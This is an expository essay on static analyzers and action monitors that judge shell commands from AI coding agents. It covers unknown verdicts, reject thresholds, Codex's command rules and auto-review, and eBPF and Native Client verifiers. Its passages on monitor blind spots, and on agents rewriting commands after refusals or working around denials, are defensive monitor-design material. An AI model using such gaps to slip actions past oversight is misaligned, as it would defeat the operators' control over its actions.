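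*Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of an app's code static analyzers miss entirely. Whole-program analyzers often start from a call graph, which records which methods may call which others. If a method is missing from the graph, the analyzer never examines it. Samhi and colleagues built call graphs for 1,000 recent Android apps with 13 published tools. They also ran each app for five minutes with random input and logged every method that started. Every method that ran should have been in the graphs, but on average the tools missed 61% of them.

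The main cause of the omissions is that much of an Android app runs without any call in the app's own code. For example, an app can hand a background task to the Android system, which then starts the method that does the work. An analyzer that doesn't model this misses that method and any others reached only through it. Methods that the app's own code never calls made up about 20% of the omissions, and the other 80% were methods that those called, directly or indirectly.

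More precise algorithms missed more methods. FlowDroid, a tool for finding data leaks, missed an average of 1,294 methods per app with its coarsest algorithm and 1,965 with its most precise one. A list of known exceptions would hardly have helped. Earlier researchers had listed 19,510 methods that the Android system may start by itself, but their list included only 379 of the roughly 1.08 million methods that ran in the experiment.

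The comparison between tools covers only the 126 apps that all of them could process, which are probably among the simplest. Five minutes of random input exercised only 8% of an average app's methods, so the number of missed methods is a lower bound. The percentage missed could rise or fall with more thorough testing. Samhi and colleagues also tried the tools on a real piece of malware, and only 4 of the 13 call graphs reached the point that triggers the malicious code.

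The two results are compatible because the gaps differ in size and the studies counted different things. Clousot examines one method at a time and doesn't need to find what calls it. If one of its assumptions is false, it gets part of the method's behavior wrong but still checks the method. An Android tool that misses a method checks nothing in it. Christakis and colleagues counted missed errors, while Samhi and colleagues counted missed code and did not establish how many errors it contained.

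An analyzer of shell commands can have both small and large gaps. If it ignores arithmetic overflow, it will rarely be wrong about which files a script writes. But if it ignores a call to an unfamiliar program, it misses everything that program does, as the Android tools did with missing methods. A monitor's developers therefore need to know how much behaviour each declared gap could hide, not just how many gaps there are.

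### SaSh: an optimistic analyzer for shell scripts

*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek et al.) describes SaSh, an analyzer that finds bugs in shell scripts before they run. Almost any script is dangerous in some unusual environment, so SaSh reports only what can go wrong under favourable conditions.

It uses symbolic execution. SaSh goes through the script as the shell would, but uses symbols for unknown values and records what must be true of them on each path. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, then determines whether a path with a harmful result is possible. To keep the number of paths manageable and avoid pointless warnings, SaSh makes several optimistic assumptions:

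- A command succeeds or fails as a whole. In reality, `rm a b c` could fail for any combination of the three files, which gives eight outcomes instead of two.
- Commands succeed, except where the script itself makes something depend on the outcome.
- A command for which SaSh has no specification has no effects.
- A loop runs at most three times by default, unless SaSh can determine the items it goes through.

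SaSh also handles `eval` only if the complete text is known, and it ignores `trap`, which sets up code to run when the script receives a signal.

The Steam updater bug from the first section shows how the method works. These are the two lines that matter:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# ... 342 more lines ...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

`$0` is the path that the user typed to start the script, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it. For `/opt/steam/update.sh`, the result is `/opt/steam`. The script changes to that directory and stores its full path, printed by `echo`, in `STEAMROOT`. If the user types only `update.sh`, there is no slash to remove, so the script tries to change to a directory called `update.sh`. This fails, so `&&` skips `echo` and `STEAMROOT` stays empty.

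SaSh doesn't know how the user will start the script, so it treats `${0%/*}` as an unknown piece of text. The `&&` makes the next step depend on whether `cd` succeeds, so SaSh splits the analysis in two:

| | If `cd` succeeds | If `cd` fails |
|---|---|---|
| `echo $PWD` | Prints the new directory | Does not run |
| `STEAMROOT` | That directory | Empty |
| `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` | Deletes that directory's contents | Deletes `/*` |

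According to its specification, `rm` deletes every path in its arguments. SaSh checks each deletion against a list of critical paths, and the solver confirms that the execution path on which `cd` fails is possible. SaSh then reports the deletion of `/*` and identifies the empty variable as the cause. If the script checks that `STEAMROOT` is not empty before calling `rm`, that execution path never reaches the deletion, and SaSh doesn't give this warning.

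The full script has 83 explicit branching points between the two lines, far too many for SaSh to explore every path. It therefore makes a quick first pass that follows only the side of each branch with more commands that can destroy something. It finds the bug in 4.8 seconds.

When users reported the bug in January 2015, its cause was less obvious. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015) quotes a user who lost all their files, including those on their external backup drive, and blamed the loss on having moved the Steam folder. According to TechRadar's *Valve investigating Steam bug that could evaporate your entire hard drive*, Steam's owner Valve said that the bug had affected a "handful of users" and that it could not reproduce it. SaSh doesn't have to reproduce the circumstances, because it only needs to consider the possibility that `cd` fails.

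### What SaSh found, and what the figures cover

Lazarek and colleagues tested SaSh on 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs. It found 115 of them, 97 within one second. In the remaining case, a script deletes a directory that the user names. This is often what the user wants, so whether it is a bug depends on what the developer intended. ShellCheck gave a relevant warning for 42 of the 116. The researchers then rewrote the code containing those 42 bugs so that it looked different but behaved the same. SaSh still found all 42, and ShellCheck found none.

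SaSh had no false positives on the corrected versions of the scripts. This shows that it can distinguish a bug from its repair, but not how often it would raise false alarms on ordinary scripts. Lazarek and colleagues also ran SaSh on 119 correct scripts from another collection, but they report only the running times. They derived SaSh's classes of bugs from the same set of documented bugs, which probably also helped its score.

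The search for new bugs is a more independent test. SaSh found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch, Kubernetes and vLLM. Lazarek and colleagues confirmed each one by hand, and maintainers had accepted 27 of the fixes by the time of writing.

Ignoring some possibilities even helped SaSh find more bugs. A version without the optimistic assumptions or other optimizations found at most 97 of the 116 bugs, because it spent its time on unimportant paths. Adding the optimistic assumptions and most of the other optimizations raised the number to 111, and the quick first pass for destructive commands found four more.

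### Allowing and refusing need different evidence

SaSh's warning about the Steam script is based on a single chain of events that the solver confirmed to be possible, which is enough to justify the warning. When SaSh reports nothing about a script, it has only failed to find such a chain among the possibilities it checked. Those possibilities exclude the effects of commands without specifications, and they cover only eight classes of mistake, such as deleting critical directories or overwriting unread data. None of these classes concerns confidentiality, so the lack of a warning is no evidence that a script keeps private files private.

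As before, Req(a) is what a sound analyzer predicts for action a, and P is what the policy permits. Write Found(a) for the effects that a bug finder has shown to be possible. If both tools are correct, the monitor has good grounds to allow the action if

Req(a) ⊆ P,

and good grounds to refuse it if Found(a) contains an effect outside P. For many actions neither condition holds:

| Action | Sound prediction | Bug finder's result | Justified response |
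|---|---|---|---|
| Write "done" to `notes.txt` in the project | Changes `notes.txt` | Nothing found | Allow |
| Run the original Steam script | Could delete any file the user can delete | Can delete `/*` | Refuse |
| Run a program that neither tool has a model of | Could do anything | Nothing found | None on this evidence |

An alarm from SaSh does not prove that harm will occur. The Steam script usually worked as intended, and SaSh's specifications could be wrong. It is still reasonable for a monitor to refuse a script when the possible harm is irreversible, particularly since the alarm gives the line and the cause, so an agent can often add the missing check and try again.

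The difference also explains why SaSh and the Shell Judge treat unfamiliar programs in opposite ways. SaSh assumes that they have no effects, to avoid unfounded alarms. The Shell Judge withholds approval, to avoid unfounded permission. Each choice suits its tool's purpose but would be a mistake in the other tool. A monitor that allowed every script in which a bug finder reported no problems could miss any bug the tool can't detect. With ShellCheck as the bug finder, it would have had no warning of 74 of the 116 documented bugs. A monitor that treated every failed proof of safety as evidence of harm would flag a great many harmless commands, and developers have little patience with false alarms.

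### Declaring assumptions and testing them

A lack of warnings from an unsound analyzer is more useful if the tool records its assumptions. *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2012) proposed a notation for this three years before the manifesto. Whenever a checker assumes something without proving it, the checker writes the assumption into the program at that point and gives it a name. It then marks each property as fully verified, verified under certain named assumptions, or not verified.

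The paper's main example is a short C# method, simplified here. It takes two objects, `c` and `d`, each holding a nonzero number, and should always return a negative result.

```
if c.value and d.value have the same sign:
    c.value = -1 * c.value
return c.value * d.value
```

The method has two errors. The first occurs when `c` and `d` are the same object, because changing the sign of one then changes the other. If the value is 3, the result is (−3) × (−3) = 9. The second error is overflow. If both values are 65,536, the product should be −2^32, but a 32-bit number cannot hold this and wraps around to 0. Clousot warns about neither error because it assumes that the objects are different and that numbers never wrap around. Pex, an automatic test generator, finds the first error but misses the second.

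With the new notation, the checker's result is that the method is correct under three assumptions. One is that the objects differ, and the other two are that neither multiplication overflows. Call these A1, A2 and A3, and let Q be the property that the result is negative. What remains to be shown is

(A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3) ∨ Q,

that is, either all three assumptions hold or the result is negative anyway. A later tool can concentrate on the cases in which an assumption fails. When Christakis and colleagues added this condition to the program, Pex found both errors. Pex tries to find inputs for every branch in the code, and each assumption gives it another branch to explore.

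The notation also reduces the number of tests needed, because fully verified methods don't need any. Christakis and colleagues did at most two hours of verification work on a list class of about 270 lines, and the test suites were 58% to 66% smaller than those Pex generated by itself. The reduction could be quite different elsewhere, because this was a single small program and they simulated the checkers' compromises in a verifier of their own choosing. *Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions*, a later paper by the same researchers, steers test generation towards the executions that a checker left unverified.

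The method covers only the compromises that the tool's developers know about and can express, and it does not protect against bugs in the checker. Some assumptions are also awkward to write down. The Clousot study left out interference between parts of a program that run at the same time, because checking for it precisely would have required assumptions at most statements.

An action monitor has an advantage over a tester because it has to judge only one action on one machine, while a tester needs to know whether an assumption holds for all the inputs that users might supply. The monitor can sometimes check an assumption just before the action runs, for example that a file name is not a link to somewhere else, although the answer may change before the command uses the file. There is no such quick check for the assumption that an unfamiliar program has no effects, so an action whose safety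 depends on that assumption remains opaque.

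## "Unknown" as a verdict of its own

An analyzer with only two verdicts has to give one of them to the actions it cannot judge. A verifier withholds approval from them, and a bug finder gives no warning about them. The alternative is a third verdict. In the notation of the previous section, an analyzer with three verdicts reports

- "safe" if Req(a) ⊆ P, so that the policy permits everything the action could do,
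- "harmful" if Found(a) contains an effect outside P,
- "unknown" if it has established neither.

If the underlying analyses are correct, the first two verdicts never conflict, because every effect in Found(a) is then also in Req(a).

"Unknown" describes what the analyzer has established about an action, not a medium level of danger. One tool may therefore report "unknown" for an action that another tool can prove safe.

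### Four reasons for the same verdict

An analyzer can end up without an answer for quite different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Reason | Example | What could settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet decided | The agent has uploaded nothing so far but may do so later | The agent's further actions |
| Not decidable by this tool | A file name comes from a server's reply | The missing value, or a more precise analysis |
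| Out of time | A script has a billion paths and the deadline passes | A longer deadline |
| No rule applies | The command starts a company's own installer | A rule for that installer |

A longer deadline doesn't help if the tool has no rule for the installer, and a new rule doesn't reveal what the server will reply. Most of the unknowns that the Shell Judge reports, such as a structure its extractor doesn't recognize, belong in the second and fourth rows.

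The second row includes "by this tool" because Rice's theorem doesn't make any particular program impossible for every analyzer to classify. For example, if somebody proves Goldbach's conjecture, an analyzer can use the proof to certify the program that opens the safe only if it finds a counterexample.

### Inconclusive verdicts while a program runs

The "not yet decided" case has an exact definition in runtime verification, which checks a running program's events against a rule about its whole run. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts. Let u be the sequence of events so far and φ the rule. The verdict is

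- true if every possible continuation of u satisfies φ,
- false if no continuation of u satisfies φ,
- inconclusive otherwise.

One of their examples is the rule that nothing bad may happen before a program has initialized itself. A similar rule for an agent would be "upload nothing until the user has approved the plan". (In their logic, such a rule also requires that the approval comes eventually.)

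| Events so far | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent reads two files | Inconclusive |
| The agent reads two files, then the user approves | True, whatever happens next |
| The agent reads two files, then uploads one | False, whatever happens next |

Bauer and colleagues argue that two verdicts would be misleading here, because the first sequence would have to share a verdict with one of the others even though the rule can still be kept or broken. They give a procedure that turns any rule in their logic into a small machine that reads events one by one and outputs the current verdict. For the upload rule, the machine needs three states, one for each verdict. It reports a violation as soon as no continuation could satisfy the rule.

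For many security rules, such as "never write to the password file", the verdict never becomes true. However long the agent has complied, its next action could break the rule, so the verdict stays inconclusive until a violation occurs. A monitor that refused every action while the verdict was inconclusive would never let the agent act. The monitor has to check instead whether the next action would make the verdict false. If that action writes to a file whose name the analyzer cannot determine, the result is again unknown, but now for the reason in the second row of the earlier table.

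Waiting doesn't always help either. No finite log can settle whether the rule "every request eventually gets an answer" holds, because an unanswered request may still get an answer later, and a log in which every request has one may continue with a request that never does. Bauer and colleagues call a sequence "ugly" if no further events could lead to a definite verdict. If the rule instead requires an answer within ten minutes, a monitor can detect a violation once that time has passed. The second half of their paper extends the three verdicts to rules about time.

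They also limit runtime verification to detecting whether a run satisfies or violates a rule. Some other part of the system has to decide how to respond.

### What an unknown is worth in SV-COMP

The annual software verification competition, SV-COMP, puts a price on each verdict. Its organizers give every tool a large set of programs, each with a property such as "this function is never called". A tool answers "true" if the program has the property and "false" if it doesn't. Under the rules in SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, everything else counts as unknown, whether the tool gave up, crashed, ran out of memory or exceeded its 15 minutes of computing time. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report that the scores have been the same since 2021:

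| Answer | Points if correct | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True | +2 | −32 |
| False | +1 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

A correct "true" earns more points than a correct "false" because the organizers expect finding a proof to be harder than finding an error. A wrong answer loses far more points than a correct one gains, so one success cannot make up for one mistake, and a tool that guesses at random ends up with a negative score.

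These scores determine how confident a tool should be before it answers. Suppose that, given everything the tool has found out, the program has the property with probability p. The expected score for "true" is

2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32,

which is positive only if p is above 32/34, or about 94.1%. For "false", let q be the probability that the program violates the property. The expected score is q − 16(1 − q) = 17q − 16, which is positive only if q is above 16/17. This is the same 94.1%. Between these limits, "unknown" is the best answer. At p = 50%, for instance, answering "true" loses 15 points on average.

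In many categories, a correct answer earns points only if a second tool confirms the evidence for it, so the real threshold is slightly higher.

The best tools often abstain. UAutomizer, the overall winner for C programs in 2026, solved 16,550 of 36,402 tasks. It raised 7 false alarms and gave 3 wrong proofs, and the validators could not confirm another 736 of its correct answers. That leaves 19,106 tasks, slightly more than half, without a usable answer. CPAchecker came second, although it solved more tasks (21,632) and gave only 4 wrong answers. The final score weights small categories as heavily as large ones and awards double points for proofs.

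Infer, a static analyzer that Facebook developed for industrial use, did much worse, scoring −131,447 in a single category in 2026. *The Static Analyzer Infer in SV-COMP* (Kettl and Lemberger, 2022) presents an adapter that lets Infer be compared with the other tools. The published total doesn't show which answers were wrong, but a bug finder can easily get such a score if its adapter answers "true" whenever the tool finds no bug. In that case, the score would be a poor measure of Infer's usefulness to programmers, who don't normally take a lack of warnings as proof that there are no bugs.

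### Chow's reject rule

SV-COMP does not penalize an unknown, but for an action monitor an unknown usually has a drawback, such as taking up a reviewer's time or interrupting a task. Chow's reject rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), takes this drawback into account. The rule comes from pattern recognition, where a machine assigns each input to a class, such as the letter an image shows. The machine may also reject an input, which means declining to classify it.

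Let P(i | x) be the probability that input x belongs to class i. The rule is to reject x if

max P(i | x) < 1 − t,

and otherwise to choose the most probable class. The threshold t depends on the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct decision:

t = (C_reject − C_correct) / (C_error − C_correct).

This threshold minimizes the expected cost, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes as the goal of Chow's model. SV-COMP's scores fit the formula if points count as negative costs. For the answer "true", t = (0 + 2) / (32 + 2) = 1/17, so a tool should answer "true" only if it is at least 16/17 certain.

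Suppose a monitor can either allow an action or ask a person, who needs three minutes to review it and is always right. If the damage from a wrongly allowed action would take 50 hours (3,000 minutes) to repair, then t = 3/3,000, and the monitor should allow the action without review only if the probability that it is harmless is at least 99.9%. If the agent works in a disposable copy that takes half an hour to rebuild, t = 3/30 and 90% is enough. Whether a command needs review therefore depends on how long the damage would take to repair, as well as on the evidence that the command is harmless.

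Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. If R(s) is the share of inputs that the machine rejects at threshold s, the error rate at threshold t is

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s).

When the threshold t rises slightly above s, the machine accepts a few more inputs and gets a share s of them wrong. Suppose that raising t from 1% to 2% reduces rejections from 30% of inputs to 20%. The machine then classifies an extra 10% of inputs and gets between 1% and 2% of those wrong, which adds between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. An operator could use this relationship to estimate a monitor's misses without knowing which actions were harmful.

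All of this assumes that the inputs come from a fixed distribution and that the machine has the correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off if the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images.

The assumption is weaker still for agents. A monitor's estimates come from past actions, and the mix of actions changes whenever the operator installs a new model or assigns a different kind of task. The monitor can also change the mix, since an agent may rewrite a command after a refusal. A static analyzer's "unknown" also doesn't come with a probability, so somebody has to estimate how often such actions are harmful, and the estimate for unfamiliar installers may be useless for unresolved file names. Chow's rule still helps show how the costs should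 affect the decision, but I would not trust its error estimates for an agent that adapts to the monitor.

### How Codex handles scripts it does not read

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally runs commands in a sandbox, and users can write rules about which commands may run outside it. Each rule specifies the words a command must begin with and one of three decisions: allow, prompt the user, or forbid. A single line of shell code can contain several commands, so Codex first has to decide whether to split the line into separate commands.

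According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words and the operators `&&`, `||`, `;` and `|`. For example, it splits `git add . && rm -rf /` into two commands, checks each against the rules, and applies the strictest decision to the whole line. A rule that allows `git add` therefore doesn't allow the deletion that follows it.

If the script contains anything more advanced, such as a variable, a wildcard, a redirection or a loop, Codex doesn't try to interpret it and instead applies the rules to the whole script as a single `bash -lc` call. Even `echo done > notes.txt` is treated this way, because it redirects output to a file. So is the `git merge-base` example that the Shell Judge can prove safe. The two tools differ widely in what they treat as unknown, and Codex's approach is much easier to implement correctly.

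This treatment prevents a permission for one command from extending to a script that Codex has not read. But nothing marks the undivided call as unread, so the rules treat it like any other command that begins with `bash`. A user who has allowed all such commands has also allowed every script that Codex leaves whole, perhaps without realizing it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns against similarly broad rules for `python` and `curl`, because they often remove the boundary that the review is supposed to guard.

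Auto-review is an optional Codex feature in which a second agent, instead of the user, reviews requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Here Codex does keep an unknown separate from a denial. If the reviewer denies a request, Codex passes on the reasons and instructs the main agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. If the review times out, Codex tells the agent so and adds that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

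A denial is information about the action, while a timeout is mostly information about the reviewer. An agent that received both as "denied" might abandon a harmless approach because the reviewer was slow.

### An abstention that lets the command run

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests a verifier that may abstain. The verifier checks whether a shell command is valid, not whether it is harmful. It checks whether the shell can parse the command, whether the program exists on the machine, and whether the program's help text lists the options used.

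The test set contained 9,930 commands for 482 tools. One fifth were valid examples from a hand-maintained collection. Althoubi produced the rest by introducing four kinds of error in equal numbers: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option and an invalid short option.

| Version of the verifier | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name only | 50.0% | 0% |
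| All checks | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All checks, with selective abstention | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The first two checks are exact for complete commands because the verifier queries the shell directly. All 198 false positives came from the option check, which flagged real options that the verifier had failed to extract from the help text. Many of these had a single dash followed by several letters, like `-la`, which could be one option or several. The third version of the verifier therefore abstains on them, which removed about 30% of the false positives.

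Althoubi points out that abstaining on errors of this form could not reduce the number of invalid commands caught in his test, because he built the test without any such errors. In real use, the verifier would let them through, and the experiment doesn't show how common they are. A small check on real output from a Claude model included 42 commands, all valid, so it provides no evidence about missed errors.

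When this verifier abstains, it admits the command. It does the same when it can't extract any options for a program, which happened for about 9% of the tools. This default is reasonable for Althoubi's purpose because he assumes an agent that makes honest mistakes, and a mistyped option often produces an error message that the agent can use to correct it. He excludes agents that try to game the check and recommends a sandbox for them. This evidence doesn't justify the same default for a monitor against harmful actions, because a valid command can still delete every file the user has.

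For file edits, the same paper makes the opposite choice: when the analysis is uncertain, it allows a command but rejects an edit. An edit in the wrong place can corrupt a file without any error message. Edits that specified line numbers did so in 99.1% of trials when the file had shifted by one line. Althoubi's remedy, Robust-Apply, looks for the surrounding code and rejects the edit if the match is ambiguous. It made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the edits to single passages in files that had changed, compared with 98% for a more permissive method.

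### The choice behind a two-valued answer

The tools discussed so far differ in what they do with an action they cannot judge:

| Tool | What it cannot judge | How it represents this | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell Judge | A program without a rule | Not approved | A language model reviews the command |
| CARE | An unparsable command with a high-risk word | Denied | The command does not run |
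| Codex's rules | A script with advanced features | One undivided call | The rules for that call decide |
| SaSh | A command without a specification | A command without effects | No warning |
| Althoubi's verifier | A program whose options it cannot extract | Abstention | The command runs |

The last column has to come from a policy, because an "unknown" verdict does not determine it. The right policy depends on how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do, which the operator often knows better than the analyzer's developers do.

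If an analyzer reports only "safe" or "harmful", its developers have already decided for every operator how to treat the commands it can't judge. Suppose it examines 1,000 commands and can prove 700 of them safe and 10 harmful. If it reports the remaining 290 as "safe", the operator sees 990 commands marked safe and can't tell, even from the log, which ones were never proved safe. If it reports all 290 as "harmful", the operator at least notices the false alarms, but may switch the analyzer off in response.

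With a separate unknown verdict, an operator can use the same analyzer under different policies. The operator can send the 290 commands to a reviewer when the agent works on a customer database and allow them when it works on a disposable copy. If the verdict also includes the reason, the operator can retry the timeouts with a longer deadline and write rules for the programs that appear most often.

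## Refusing what cannot be shown safe

The oldest policy for an action with an unknown verdict is to refuse it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed this policy in 1975 as "fail-safe defaults," one of eight principles for protecting information in computers, and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. A system that follows the principle denies access unless a rule grants it, so a file that no rule mentions stays inaccessible.

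Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for refusing by default. First, the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some objects, and it is safer to refuse access to those. Second, a mistake in rules that list what to allow tends to make the system refuse something it should allow, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in rules that list what to forbid tends to make it allow something it should refuse, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The Shell Judge follows this principle by withholding approval from programs it has no rule for.

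### The argument when nobody is watching

Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about computers that many people shared. Some of their premises are weaker for an agent that works unattended.

A person who can't open a file complains to the administrator, but an agent usually tries something else, and the operator may see only the finished work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents with and without strict security restrictions. On the tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that stopped early hardly changed (2.4% without restrictions and 2.7% with them), but timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% of runs and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. An operator could easily mistake these timeouts and wrong solutions for ordinary model failures. Wrong refusals are therefore easy to notice only if the monitor logs them and somebody reads the log.

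A person also has to correct the rule, because the agent shouldn't have the authority to do so. That may take a minute during the day, but at night the delay can ruin the whole run.

The argument also assumes that a refusal leaves things as they were. Refusing a single file does, but refusing one step in a longer job may not. Suppose an agent stops a web service, updates its database, and then asks to restart the service with a script that the monitor can't analyze. If the monitor refuses, the service stays down until someone restarts it. The monitor could prevent this by judging all three steps before the first one runs, but agents often choose a step only after seeing the result of the previous one.

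The premise that wrong permissions go unnoticed, on the other hand, is even stronger for unattended agents, because nobody sees the commands as they run and an agent can repeat a harmful one many times before anyone looks. Refusal is still the better default where missing a harmful command could do serious damage, but operators will find the problems it causes harder to see than Saltzer and Schroeder expected.

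### The eBPF verifier

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, applies this default to whole programs. Its eBPF mechanism lets users add small programs to the kernel, for instance to process network traffic. A faulty one could crash the machine or give an attacker control of it, so the kernel runs a static analyzer, the eBPF verifier, on every such program before loading it. According to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow, and terminates on all inputs. If the verifier can't establish all three, the kernel rejects the program.

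*SafeBPF* (2024) describes the verifier's two passes. The first rejects programs with unbounded loops, unreachable instructions or jumps outside the program. It also rejects programs longer than 4,096 instructions for ordinary users or one million for privileged ones. The second simulates the program and tracks what kind of value each register, a storage slot in the processor, contains. For example, if a program adds two memory addresses, the verifier treats the result as a plain number and rejects any later instruction that uses it as an address.

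The first pass prevents many hard questions from arising. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, like the one in the first section, needs a loop without a known bound, so the verifier would reject the loop without having to determine whether the conjecture is true.

This default protects the kernel from programs that the verifier can't analyze, but not from mistakes in the verifier. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that a logical bug in the verifier can let a malicious program through. The verifier is large and changes with every kernel release, so it is increasingly hard to keep correct.

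### Native Client

Google's Native Client let web pages run machine code in the browser. Its aim, according to Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009), in *Native Client*, was to give web applications the speed of ordinary programs without making them less safe. But machine code for Intel-compatible processors is hard to analyze, because instructions differ in length and nothing marks where each one begins. Take these five bytes, written in hexadecimal:

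`B8 0F 05 00 00`

If the processor starts at the first byte, it reads the whole sequence as one instruction, which puts the number 1,295 into a register. If it starts at the second byte, it reads `0F 05`, which calls the operating system on a 64-bit machine. When a program computes a jump address while running, an analyzer may not be able to tell which instructions the processor will execute.

Native Client accepted only code whose layout ruled out this ambiguity. A special compiler arranged the instructions in 32-byte blocks so that no instruction crossed from one block into the next. Before each computed jump, it added an instruction that rounded the destination down to the start of a block. Before the program ran, a validator read the code from beginning to end to check that it followed these rules. The validator also checked that every jump with a fixed destination led to the start of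 an instruction, according to Chrome's *NaCl SFI model on x86-64 systems*. If the code followed all the rules, this one reading found every instruction that the processor could execute. Otherwise, the validator rejected the program.

The validator never had to work out where a computed jump would go, because the added instruction limited the jump to destinations that the validator had already examined. The Register's *Google Native Client* (2011) traces the idea to software-based fault isolation, a technique from the early 1990s that was not feasible on Intel-compatible processors in its original form.

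Programmers had to recompile their code for Native Client, but they didn't have to prove anything about it. The compiler produced the required layout.

### Proof-carrying code

The supplier of a program often knows things about it that are hard to rediscover from the finished code. Proof-carrying code, the subject of a 1997 paper by George Necula, uses this knowledge. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the safety policy of the host, the computer that will run it. The host works out from the code what the proof has to establish, checks each step, and runs the program only if the proof is valid. The host doesn't need to trust the supplier, because an invalid proof fails the check.

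This helps because it is usually much easier to check a proof than to find one. Take the earlier script in which n started at 1 or 5 and a loop raised it three times, where the simple analyzer found only the interval [1, ∞). Suppose the supplier instead provides the statement "after k passes, n is 1 + k or 5 + k". The host then has to check only two things:

- The statement is true before the first pass, when k = 0 and n is 1 or 5.
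- If it is true after k passes, it is still true after one more, which adds 1 to n.

The list in the script has three items, so n ends at 4 or 8. This answer is exact, and the host didn't have to search for it.

Such a statement is called a loop invariant. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes that a tool outside the Linux kernel find invariants and proofs, so that the kernel only has to check them. If the tool fails to find a proof, it can tell whether there is a counterexample, an invariant is missing, or the proof needs a kind of reasoning it doesn't support. The programmer then knows whether to correct the program or help the tool. The prototype handles only a subset of eBPF programs so far.

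### Safe programs that the kernel rejects

The existing eBPF verifier has to find its own proofs under strict limits on time and memory, so it rejects some safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects made to resolve problems with the verifier. The original program was safe in every case. The most common problem, in 27 cases, was that a program exceeded the verifier's internal limits, so the developers split or simplified it. The developers of BMC, which speeds up the data store Memcached, had to divide their code into seven programs. These cases show the extra work that wrong rejections create for developers, but not how often such rejections occur, because the sample contains only cases that led to a change.

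Whether the verifier accepts a program can also depend on how the compiler translates it. The same study found that many eBPF programs pass the verifier at only one optimization level. A talk at the 2021 Linux Plumbers Conference described developers changing their source code or turning off compiler optimizations until the verifier accepted the result.

Developers notice these rejections immediately, as Saltzer and Schroeder would have expected, but can't always fix them quickly. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that the error message identifies the instruction where verification stopped, although the program may have lost the necessary property much earlier. In 2026, Linux developers redesigned these messages to include the events that led to the failure (*History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.h*, 2026).

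Cai and colleagues give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program has a buffer of 800 bytes and writes two records into it. The first record takes up s bytes, where s is between 0 and 800. The second starts directly after it and has at most 800 − s bytes. It therefore ends at byte

s + (800 − s) = 800

at the latest, which is within the buffer. But the verifier tracks the start and the length of the second record as two separate intervals, both [0, 800]. Their sum is [0, 1600], so the verifier concludes that the program might write past the end of the buffer. It has lost the information that a later start always means a shorter record.

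Some analyses do track such relations between values, but Cai and colleagues consider these analyses impractical inside the kernel because they take too long and would add a lot of code that has to be correct.

### Proofs made outside the kernel

Sun (2025), in the patch series *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, proposes to keep the verifier and add proofs only where it would otherwise reject a program. The system is called BCF, for eBPF Certificate Framework. Let P be the conditions under which the program reaches the doubtful instruction, and C the condition that makes the instruction safe. The kernel constructs the formula

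P ∧ ¬C,

which describes a run that reaches the instruction when it is unsafe. If no values satisfy the formula, no such run exists. The kernel sends the formula to a solver running as an ordinary program, the solver looks for a proof that it is unsatisfiable, and the kernel checks that proof.

For the program with two records, P is 0 ≤ s ≤ 800 and ¬C is s + (800 − s) > 800. The left side of ¬C simplifies to 800, and 800 > 800 is false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The actual proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps deal only with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

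With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The 512 came from a collection of 1,588 compiled files and were not all independent. Sun explained in a later message that some were compiled from the same source code in different ways, and that the verifier analyzed these versions differently. The result is still a large improvement in precision, and the kernel continues to reject any program for which it receives no valid proof.

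The division of labour keeps most of the complexity out of the kernel. Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, while the checker has about 5,000. The checker processed the largest proofs, at 8.4 megabytes, in under about three seconds.

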